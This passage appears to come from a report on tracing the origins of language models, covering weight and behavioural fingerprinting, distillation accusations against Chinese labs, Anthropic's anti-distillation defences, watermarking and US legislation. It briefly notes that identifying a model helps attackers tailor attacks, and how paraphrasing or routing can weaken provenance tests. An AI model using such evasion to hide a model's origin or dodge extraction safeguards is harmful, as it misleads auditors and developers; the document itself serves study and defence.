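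*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) calculated the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of how widely they spread, in each of four matrices from the attention part of every layer. This gives four curves per model, with one point for each layer. The curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

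The measure is unaffected by reordering, and it linked Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B to the smaller model from which Alibaba had openly upcycled it. On LeaFBench it did better than HuRef, detecting 99% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But LeaFBench does not cover every kind of change, and Zhang and Goldstein had to add upcycled models to their comparison separately.

The measure also reduces billions of weights to a few dozen points per curve, and two smooth curves that both rise with depth will correlate strongly, whatever makes them rise. Yoon and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, where most of the models they tested differ in size and so are unlikely to be copies of one another. So a similar training recipe may be enough to produce a high score. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) also found that the measure could not cleanly separate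 independently trained models from differently sized models of one series. Pangu's 0.927 is suspicious, but it is not far enough above 0.9 to prove that Huawei copied anything.

HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but it is not evidence about the weights, because a company can run its own weights with someone else's code.

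Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that Huawei had built it entirely on its own Ascend chips. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. Referring to that code would explain the copyright notice. The point about chips is weaker, because a company can also use its own chips to continue training someone else's model. HonestAGI's paper later disappeared from GitHub, but a web archive kept a copy, according to The Decoder.

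Neither side's public case settles Pangu's origin. HonestAGI relied on a summary of the weights even though it had the weights themselves, and Huawei answered with assertions. The results of a test that matches individual units or embeddings would be much harder to explain away. Zhang and Goldstein later included Pangu in their model comparison but still list its origin as unclear.

### Upstage's Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

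In January 2026, Upstage faced a similar accusation that it had derived a newer model, Solar Open, from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The evidence was a very high cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation layers.

A normalisation layer keeps the numbers passing through a model within a steady range, then multiplies each by a learned scale. Developers normally start every scale at 1, and many stay fairly close to one another. The rule that unrelated weights score about 0 does not hold for these scales, because it depends on positive and negative products cancelling, and nearly all the products here are positive.

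If two unrelated models each have scales that average 1 and typically vary by 0.1, the expected cosine similarity between their lists of scales is about 1² / (1² + 0.1²) = 0.99. This is nearly the score of identical lists, only because both lists consist of numbers close to 1. Subtracting each list's average before comparing, which gives the ordinary correlation, lowers the expected score to 0.

The method of Zhu and colleagues would also have revealed the mistake. Shuffling the scales of one of these unrelated models leaves the similarity at about 0.99, so about half the shuffled copies would match as well as the original, giving a p-value of about 0.5. Comparing Solar Open with a third model known to have been developed independently would have been an even simpler check.

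Cisco includes normalisation layers among its five signals because they stay stable during fine-tuning. However, a stable feature is useless as a fingerprint if unrelated models share it. The signal may still help if the kit corrects for the common average, but it should not support an accusation on its own.

Upstage replied that it had trained Solar Open from scratch, and it publicly presented its training records. If Upstage started from random numbers, the earliest saved versions of the model should not match GLM-4.5-Air, and each later version should match the one before it. An outsider with those files can check both using the tests that Zhu and colleagues describe, which would not be possible with the finished weights alone.

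## What can be learned from a model's answers when its weights are hidden?

If Pellam hosts WardNote, the hospital can only send text and study the replies. Models often give wrong answers to direct questions such as "Who created you?" *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave a false name or maker. SOLAR-10.7B, which Upstage built from Mistral's layers, answered that it was GPT-3, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind as its maker. This is usually because the developer trained the model on text generated by other companies' models, typically OpenAI's. An operator can also dictate the answer in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that it places before each user's message.

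Black-box tests rely on subtle patterns in a model's answers. When a sentence could reasonably continue in several ways, which continuation the model is most likely to produce depends on its training, and fine-tuning changes only some of these tendencies. A derivative should therefore match its base model's continuations more often than those of unrelated models.

### Counting matching words

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) builds a statistical test on this idea. The tester starts with a large set of short, unfinished sentences whose next word is hard to guess, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". A prompt like "To be or not to" would be useless because nearly every model continues it with "be".

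The tester gives the same T sentences to the suspect model, g, and the suspected base, f, and looks only at the first text fragment each one adds. Their similarity is the share of sentences on which these fragments match:

μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If a service's output is partly random, the tester can submit each sentence several times and take the most frequent continuation.

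Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the tester needs a baseline. The tester picks control models that do the same kind of work as the suspected base but cannot be ancestors of the suspect, and measures how often each one agrees with the suspect. The null hypothesis for each control is that the suspect agrees with the suspected base no more often than with that control.

Suppose the hospital's testers send 1,000 sentences to WardNote. It agrees with Halden-8B on 600 of them and with the closest control on 480. If the testers treat the two results as independent samples, the difference in standard errors is

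z = (0.60 − 0.48) / √(2 × 0.54 × 0.46 / 1000) ≈ 5.4

where 0.54 is the average of the two rates. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in ten million trials.

The samples are not really independent, because every model gets the same sentences. Suppose Halden-8B and the control both matched WardNote on 400 sentences, which leaves 200 that only Halden-8B matched and 80 that only the control matched. A paired test uses only those 280 sentences and gives z = (200 − 80)/√280 ≈ 7.2. The evidence is stronger because the test excludes the easy sentences, on which both models agree. With much less overlap between the two models' matches, z would fall below 5.4.

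With ten controls, the tester makes ten comparisons, and any of them could pass by chance. Nikolić and colleagues therefore use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the ten p-values and sets a separate limit for each. The smallest must be no more than 0.05/10, the next no more than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The tester concludes that the suspect is a derivative only if all ten pass. If the tester has no particular base in mind, they start with a list of candidates, pick the one that agrees most with the suspect, and compare it with all the other candidates and the controls.

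Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. With 3,000 sentences per model, 90–95% of the derivations it reported were real (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real ones (its recall). It needed only 500 sentences for about the same accuracy when they were the ones on which the known models disagreed most. All of these models were smaller than Halden-8B, and far smaller than the ones behind Cursor's or Harvey's products.

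The 5% significance level covers only bad luck in the choice of sentences, so it is not the rate of false accusations. A false accusation can also happen because an unrelated model really is more similar to the suspect than any of the controls are. Two sizes of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, agreed on 64% of sentences, more than WardNote and Halden-8B did in the example, even though Nikolić and colleagues class the two GPT-2 models as separately pre-trained. Using more sentences can therefore make the test less precise. On the larger of their two collections, going from 500 sentences to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the bigger sample also picked up weak similarities between unrelated models.

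The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision was 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other, which included medical and coding models. If the suspected base is a medical model like Corvane Clinical, the controls should include other medical models so that ordinary medical phrasing is not mistaken for evidence of descent.

### Models inside applications

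Customers rarely interact with a bare model. Given "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", a base model might add "operation", while a chat assistant might begin "It sounds like you are writing a story". Their answers can differ from the first word even when the two models share almost all their weights.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, scored pairs of models by the agreement measure of Nikolić and colleagues, first sending every model plain text and then using each model's normal interface, which for most was a chat format. The AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, fell from 0.988 to 0.556, where 0.5 is guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original test, because Zhang and colleagues used the raw agreement rate without control models, which would have corrected for a suspect that rarely agrees with any other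 model. But controls cannot help much if the suspect begins most replies with the same few words.

Pasquini and colleagues designed LLMmap for applications, and it needs only text replies. Their main purpose was security testing, since an attacker who knows the model can tailor an attack to it. The tester sends eight queries, including questions about the model's maker and training, requests the model should refuse, and sentences that mix languages. False answers also help identify a model. For example, Phi-3-mini calls itself GPT-4, whereas the larger Phi-3-medium correctly calls itself Phi. Standard software turns each question and reply into a list of numbers, and a small neural network matches these lists to a known model.

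The network has to recognise a model whatever the application around it does. To train it for this, Pasquini and colleagues ran each model under 75 configurations that varied the system prompt and the amount of randomness. Some configurations used retrieval, in which the application looks up documents and adds passages from them to the prompt. The researchers then tested the network on configurations not used in training.

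LLMmap correctly identified which of 42 model versions it was querying 95% of the time, and about 90% of the time with only three queries. These figures apply only when the model is one of the 42, all from 2024 or earlier. Another version of LLMmap stores a signature for each model, so users can add new models without retraining the network. This version correctly identified models left out of its training 81% of the time.

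LLMmap is designed to tell model versions apart, not to establish whether one model descends from another. One of its most common mistakes was confusing Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct with Smaug, a fine-tuned derivative. Such errors lower its accuracy, but the resemblance behind them is useful for tracing origins. If the hospital ran LLMmap on WardNote without a stored signature for Pellam Edge, the closest match might be Halden-8B or an unrelated model with a similar style.

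Stemma looks for inherited mistakes instead. Its name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use shared variants to work out how copies are related. The tester needs the source model's internal scores, which in practice means having its weights, but needs only text from the suspect model.

To build a fingerprint of Halden-8B, a tester would give it 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public exam set, each with its four options in four different orders. Correct answers are poor evidence because all good models share them, so the tester would look for wrong ones. The tester would keep a question if Halden-8B usually chooses the same wrong option whatever the order and clearly prefers it to the others, while an unrelated model mostly doesn't choose it. The 40 best questions would form the fingerprint.

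Selecting the questions makes it much easier to tell a related model from an unrelated one. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B made the same choice as its base on 32, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled ones. With the threshold set to flag no more than 1% of the unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of the related ones. There were only 672 unrelated pairs, so this limit allowed at most six false alarms, and a different set of models could easily shift the threshold.

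They also changed how the suspect models were run. They added system prompts (one told the model to imitate Stephen Hawking), asked for step-by-step reasoning, inserted one or three retrieved passages, and varied the randomness. Stemma then found 93.5% of related pairs at the same false-alarm limit. But this set contained only the original developers' base and instruction-tuned models, without the fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies that made the first trial harder, so the result doesn't show that extra instructions make detection easier.

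WardNote has both difficulties because Corvane fine-tuned the model, Pellam compressed it, and the program may add pages of patient notes to every prompt. The program may also refuse any task except summarising records. Stemma counts an unusable reply as a mismatch, so a program that never answers multiple-choice questions would look unrelated to Halden-8B even if it ran an exact copy.

Many services use model routing, which sends each request to one of several models, for instance a cheap one for easy requests and a larger one for the rest. This is a problem for the tests of Nikolić and colleagues, LLMmap and Stemma, which all assume that a single model answers every query. In the earlier example, suppose only a fifth of the sentences reach Halden's derivative, and the model that handles the others agrees with Halden-8B no more than with the control. The gap of 120 matches shrinks to 24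 and z to about 1.1, which is not significant. Routing by difficulty could make the result worse, because the short test sentences might all go to the cheap model while the patient records go to the larger one.

Most tests of this kind also assume that nobody is deliberately hiding the model's origin.

### Testing against the order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a base model and its derivative. In such cases, no similarity threshold can separate the related pairs from the unrelated ones, which limits similarity tests more fundamentally than the interface does.

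One test uses the random order in which the original developer fed in its training texts, which an independent developer could match only by luck. A model predicts texts from late in its training slightly better than early ones, because later training partly overwrites what came before. If WardNote descends from Halden-8B, it should therefore predict the texts from late in Halden's training slightly better than the early ones.

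Halden would take a random sample of n training texts, obtain the probability that WardNote's model gives to each, and compute the rank correlation ρ between these probabilities and the texts' positions in training. Subtracting the scores of an unrelated model first removes some of the noise, since some texts are easy for any model. If the models are independent, the true correlation is zero, and the p-value follows from

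t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

The effect on a single text is tiny, but it can be detected across many texts. A correlation of 0.02 gives t = 0.6 with 1,000 texts, which could easily arise by chance, but t = 6.3 with 100,000 texts, which chance would produce less than once in a billion trials.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models, whose base models had 1 to 12 billion weights. All but six had p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less. Shared training data cannot cause a false alarm, because two developers who shuffle the same texts separately will get different orders. The test also shows which model was derived from the other, whereas comparing finished weights usually cannot. Halden chose its order at random during its own training, so a model that already existed could not reflect that order.

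However, this test needs much more information than the others. The tester needs Halden's training texts and their order, so Halden can run the test, but the hospital cannot unless Halden shares them. The tester also needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to texts the tester chooses, and a chat window shows only the model's replies. The tester can estimate these probabilities from repeated replies, but this takes many more queries.

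Kuditipudi and colleagues also describe tests for when Halden has only some text that it suspects came from its model. In one, Halden starts from a version of the model saved near the end of training and repeats the last 1% or so of training several times, each time with the data in a new order. If the text is clearly more probable under the real model than under these copies, it probably came from the real model or a derivative. A few hundred tokens, less than a page of writing, can be enough. Another test takes less compute because it requires no retraining. It counts the phrases that the text shares with early and late training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens.

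### Is the host running the model it advertises?

Sometimes the customer knows which model it should be getting and wants to check. Suppose Pellam's contract promises the full Corvane Clinical, but Pellam serves the 4-bit version to save money. The tests of descent can't detect this, because the 4-bit version also descends from Corvane Clinical. The hospital has to test the stricter hypothesis that the service's answers come from the same probability distribution as the promised model's.

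The hospital needs a reference copy to compare with Pellam's service, which it can get by running Corvane's published weights with the same system prompt and settings. It sends the same prompts to both many times and compares how often each answer appears. Suppose the reference copy answers one prompt with "fracture" 70% of the time, and Pellam's service does so 60% of the time. With 100 answers from each, the gap gives z ≈ 1.5, which could be chance. With 1,000 from each, z is about 4.7, which chance would rarely produce. In practice, a tester would spread the queries over many prompts, pool the answers, and shuffle the labels "reference" and "service" to see how large a gap arises by chance, much as Zhu and colleagues shuffled hidden units in their test of weights.

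A significant difference does not prove that Pellam cheated, because an undisclosed system prompt or a different randomness setting would also cause one. The hospital would have to ask Pellam about these first. A match is easier to interpret, but it covers only the prompts and days tested.

Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, but they can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, or today's answers with last month's. These comparisons may reveal a change without identifying the new model. Zhang and colleagues mention two recent methods for auditing such services, one based on the ranks of a service's outputs and the other on how stable its answers are near the limits of its knowledge.

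### NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

NVIDIA's Nemotron family is a useful test case because NVIDIA documents where its models come from. Some started from Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own. Chang and colleagues checked whether two kinds of fingerprint agree with this record. Cisco's fingerprints come from the weights, while VAIL's come from behaviour, specifically the raw scores a model gives to possible next fragments of text when run on fixed inputs. VAIL uses these scores to approximate the model as a simple linear map, then records how strongly that map stretches its inputs in different directions. An ordinary chat customer sees the model's written answers but not these scores.

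Chang and colleagues identified the models most similar to each Nemotron model, taking the nearest 15 in Cisco's catalogue of 184 and the nearest 100 in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159, or about 8% of each. They then divided Qwen's share of these neighbours by its share of the whole catalogue. They call the result enrichment, and a value of 1 means no more Qwen neighbours than chance would give.

For the Nemotron models built on Qwen weights, enrichment was 1.74 with Cisco's fingerprints (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02) and 1.89 with VAIL's (1.53 to 2.24). Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen weights, showed no significant enrichment under either method. For all Nemotron models together, enrichment was 1.27 with Cisco's fingerprints and 1.46 with VAIL's, and the interval for Cisco's just included 1.

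The average share of Qwen neighbours also followed the documented origins:

| Documented base weights | Cisco, from weights | VAIL, from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Chang and colleagues tested this order by randomly reassigning the shares among the three groups 100,000 times. The p-values were 0.00001 for Cisco and 0.00002 for VAIL. These values apply to the order as a whole, and the very low Llama figures may explain much of why they are so small. The gap between the Qwen group and NVIDIA's own models is less clear, at least in VAIL's data, where the medians were 25% and 21%.

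Individual models also varied widely around these averages. In VAIL's catalogue, Qwen models made up 0 to 54% of the 100 nearest neighbours of models documented as built on Qwen, and 1 to 38% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. Because these ranges overlap, a buyer could not use this share to classify an individual model. Some Qwen-based Nemotron models may have few Qwen neighbours because Nemotron models resemble one another, so other Qwen-based Nemotron models fill most of the nearest places.

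NVIDIA's own models are at chance level when measured by weights but above it when measured by behaviour. Chang and colleagues suggest that training data or teacher models could have passed on behaviour without weights, but they cannot rule out differences between the two catalogues or sampling variation as the explanation.

The paper limits what it concludes from the study. NVIDIA's documents determined the groups, and the fingerprints only agreed with them, so the study did not independently discover any model's ancestry. Similar behaviour can also come from shared data, shared design or similar training goals. The results do not show where the training data came from, whether Alibaba has any control over a running system, or whether a model is safe to use. The sizes of the effects depend on which models are in each catalogue. Several Nemotron models are also close variants of one another,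 so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

### Screening many systems

Checking one suspicion with a test is much easier than searching a whole sector. Suppose researchers find a backdoor in Halden-8B, and a health authority screens 10,000 hospital systems for derivatives. Its test detects 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 2% of unrelated systems, about as good as the published results.

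If 5% of the systems descend from Halden-8B, the test correctly flags 425 of the 500 derivatives and wrongly flags 190 of the other 9,500. About 69% of the flags are right. If only 1% are derivatives, it correctly flags 85 and wrongly flags 198, so only 30% are right. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a share p of real derivatives, the proportion of correct flags is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

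Benchmarks avoid this problem because derivatives are common in them. In the larger collection that Nikolić and colleagues used, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives. A precision of 90–95% there would not hold in a sector where one system in a hundred is a derivative. Even with Stemma's reported 87.8% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, only 47% of flags in that sector would be correct.

Asking the 283 flagged suppliers for their documents or weight files would be a better second step than running another behavioural test on their systems. A second test with the same error rates would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, leaving about 72 correct flags and 4 wrong ones. But the two tests are likely to share some errors, for instance when an unrelated model was trained on much the same data as Halden-8B.

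The authority would still have missed 15 of the 100 real derivatives, so a hospital should ask Pellam which base model WardNote uses even after a negative result.

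## Can anyone tell that a model was trained on another model's outputs?

A student model trained by distillation may share no weights with its teacher. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) trained small Llama models on reasoning generated by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing weights would correctly trace those students to Llama but would not reveal Qwen's role.

The evidence has to come from the teacher model's request logs or the student model's answers. The company that hosts the teacher has the logs, which can show that another company collected the teacher's answers but usually not that it trained on them. Anyone with access to the student can look for traces of the teacher in its answers. These traces can suggest that someone trained the student on the teacher's answers, but they can't show who collected those answers or how.

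### What Anthropic found in its logs

The most detailed public accusations come from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In its February 2026 report *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. According to the report, the companies got access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

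Anthropic says that it identified the companies from IP addresses, shared infrastructure and metadata (the technical details attached to each request), and that other firms had seen some of the same activity. The metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

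In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company for which it published a count.

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
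| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |

The totals are misleading because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average if Alibaba's campaign ran for three full months. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a student model learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that training on a teacher's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, and that using them well is a research problem.

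Anthropic's September report also claims that Alibaba turned Claude's written reasoning into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. SenseTime, another of the seven, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, then used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. If that is right, Anthropic's logs contain parts of the training process itself, which is much better evidence than a count of requests. But Anthropic has published only descriptions of its logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The report also includes no test of whether the finished Qwen models behave like Claude.

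### Kimi K3

In a July accusation about Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He cited information held by the US government. He also said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to The Insider's Russian-language report, *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Researchers responded that nobody had published evidence for the claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

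Anthropic's September report gives Kratsios little support on this point. Its section on distillation does not mention K3, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes was Zhipu's. The report covers selected cases, so the omission doesn't prove him wrong, but the public still can't check what he said.

The report separately accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted training data from them, and that DeepSeek did much the same.

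Forwarding complicates any test of a hosted model. Soon after K3's launch, people shared a screenshot of it calling itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, then found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, so he must have tested a hosted version. His result could mean that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs or that the hosted service forwarded some prompts to Claude. Repeating the test on a downloaded copy of K3 would rule out forwarding.

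### The Chinese replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. The Chinese government called such accusations "groundless", and its commerce ministry later said they had no factual or legal basis, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies. These statements do not address the accounts, the metadata or the timing that Anthropic describes.

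### Anthropic's countermeasures

On 12 October, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The defences mainly protect the reasoning Claude writes out before an answer, because another model can learn more from those steps than from the answer alone.

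ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and punishes persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. On several recent models, new accounts using Claude's API can no longer edit the messages or instructions around stored reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges on a help page that such edits also have legitimate uses.

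Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, the classifier could still wrongly block up to 10,000 of every ten million legitimate ones. The estimated 90 to 99% reduction is harder to judge, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises and would not see a laboratory buying old transcripts from a reseller.

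### Why a resemblance is weak evidence

Once the answers have left the teacher's servers, an investigator has to examine the student. The easiest sign to notice is a model giving a false name, but the LLMmap study found that many models do this. A model can learn to say "I am Claude" from chatbot text on the web, even if its developer never sent Claude a request. Two models can also share phrases and mistakes because their developers used the same public dataset or because both learned from a third model.

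The value of a clue therefore depends on how common it is among models that nobody distilled from the suspected teacher. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and so do 40% of models whose developers only used recent web text. An investigator who began with even odds should raise the probability of distillation only to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%

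A rare clue would be much stronger evidence. If only 1% of the other models gave the name, the same calculation would yield about 99%. Finding the real percentage of other models that give the name requires testing comparable models of the same age, because the amount of chatbot text on the web keeps growing.

### Testing for particular answers

Researchers can get past a general resemblance by asking whether a student has learned particular texts. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) builds on membership inference, a family of methods for deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. These methods use the model's loss on the text, which measures how badly it predicts each fragment:

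L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | earlier text)

Here T is the number of fragments and p is the probability the model gives to the fragment that actually comes next. If the model gives every fragment a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.4 it is 0.92. Models usually have a lower loss on texts from their training data, but they also have a low loss on any text that is easy to predict, so the tester needs something to compare the loss with.

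Logs would give a company an unusually good way to test whether another model, the student, was trained on its model's answers. Anthropic could take the answers it sent to the suspicious accounts and have the same version of Claude write new answers to similar requests. Both sets would sound like Claude, so a student trained only on Claude's prose from the web should predict them about equally well. If the student predicted the logged answers clearly better, it was probably trained on them. Anthropic would need the probabilities the student assigns to the text of each answer, which it could compute for any open-weight model. The laboratory training the student could weaken the test by having another model paraphrase the answers first.

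Chen and Du estimate the baseline by training their own comparison models, called shadow models. Some learn from the teacher's reasoning, and others learn only from reference answers to the same kind of task. They measure how well the suspect and each shadow model predict the teacher's reasoning, then use the shadow models' scores to convert the suspect's score into a p-value. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and suspects trained from Llama-3.2-3B, the test identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02.

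This result is encouraging, but the study was small and preliminary, and the comparison was easy. The independent models had seen no reasoning from any teacher, whereas a real competitor's model will have learned from plenty of written reasoning, some of it by other chatbots. Telling Claude's reasoning from another model's is harder. The test could also be too expensive for large models. If the tester simply ranks the suspect among independent shadow models, much as Zhu and colleagues ranked a model among its shuffled copies, a p-value of 0.02 requires at least 49 shadow models. Training that many is affordable at 3 billion weights each, but not at 2.8 trillion, the size of Kimi K3.

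*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the questions, not the teacher's answers. The tester has the suspect model answer each question by always choosing the most probable next fragment, and checks how probable each chosen fragment was. On questions from its distillation data, a distilled model chose more fragments with a probability close to 1 than on other questions. The test can help reconstruct what was in a dataset, but it is poor evidence of which model was the teacher, because a model trained on the same questions with human-written solutions might show the same pattern.

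### Watermarked text

A teacher's owner can prepare evidence by watermarking the teacher's answers. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" and which is "red" at each step, and the model slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green words, which should make up about 50% of ordinary text.

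*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) introduced the idea of looking for this pattern in a student. If the student trains on enough watermarked text, it picks up a faint preference for the same green words. The tester collects N words from the student, counts the green ones, g, and computes

z = (g − N/2) / √(N/4)

If 52% of the student's words are green, a sample of 1,000 words gives a z of only about 1.3, which could easily be chance. A sample of 100,000 words gives a z of about 12.6, which is too high to be chance. The tester should count each repeated phrase only once, because repetitions are not independent evidence.

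Unlike the loss-based tests, the watermark test can work from the student's text alone. It also rules out some innocent explanations, since two developers with similar methods would not produce the same secret pattern. However, the owner must have switched the watermark on before the distillation began, and paraphrasing can weaken it. The student may also have picked up watermarked text from the public web. The owner could make that explanation less likely by using a separate key for suspicious accounts, so that a match would point to the answers those accounts received.

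### What would the United States have to prove?

The main proposal for punishing distillation is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga put forward in April 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the draft would direct the government to identify entities in China and Russia that improperly query and copy American models. The government would then have to consider sanctions, either through the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, or through the president's emergency economic powers under a 1977 law. The administration promised a crackdown the same month, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026).

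The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass it. Reports from July differ on how far it had got. On 10 July, *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (虎嗅网, 2026), from a Chinese technology site, said that the whole House had passed it. On 29 July, a Taiwanese report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), mentioned only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection.

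Critics say the bill relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. It would also create a public list of offenders without demanding much evidence, so the government might just repeat what AI companies told it. Critics want companies listed only for deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and they want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence in each case. The summary seems the more important safeguard. Under a terms-of-service standard, Anthropic's logs could be enough to put a company on the list even if none of the answers had been used to train a model.

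The Commerce Department can use the Entity List without a new law from Congress. To list a company, the department must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company acts against American national security or foreign policy. In April, the House China committee recommended evaluating DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for listing and referring cases to the Justice Department. Hansen was still calling for Entity List sanctions in November.

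Courts would require more evidence. 虎嗅网 explains that prosecutors would struggle to reach suspects abroad under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act would have to connect the teacher's outputs to the competitor's capabilities. Logs alone rarely establish that connection. A membership test or a watermark could help, but proving that a model contains traces of Claude's answers would not prove that its coding ability came from them.

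A bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). Such guidance could give companies and officials a common standard of evidence. It would have to cover bought transcripts as well as fake accounts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on conversations that resellers had recorded. A rule that applied only when a laboratory committed account fraud itself might not cover that purchase.

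## How can a deployed model be made to prove which model it is?

The tests described so far look for traces that nobody left on purpose. Identifying a model is easier when someone has prepared for it. Before release, a developer can train a secret mark into the model or sign its files. A host can run the model on a processor that reports which weights it has loaded, or attach to each answer a proof of which model produced it. These measures must be set up in advance, so they do little to identify unmarked copies already in circulation.

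### Secret questions and answers

Suppose Halden wants to recognise Halden-8B in other firms' products. Before releasing the model, Halden can fine-tune it to give unusual answers to questions that only Halden knows. If WardNote later gives the same answers, its model very probably descends from Halden-8B. Halden needs only WardNote's text replies to check.

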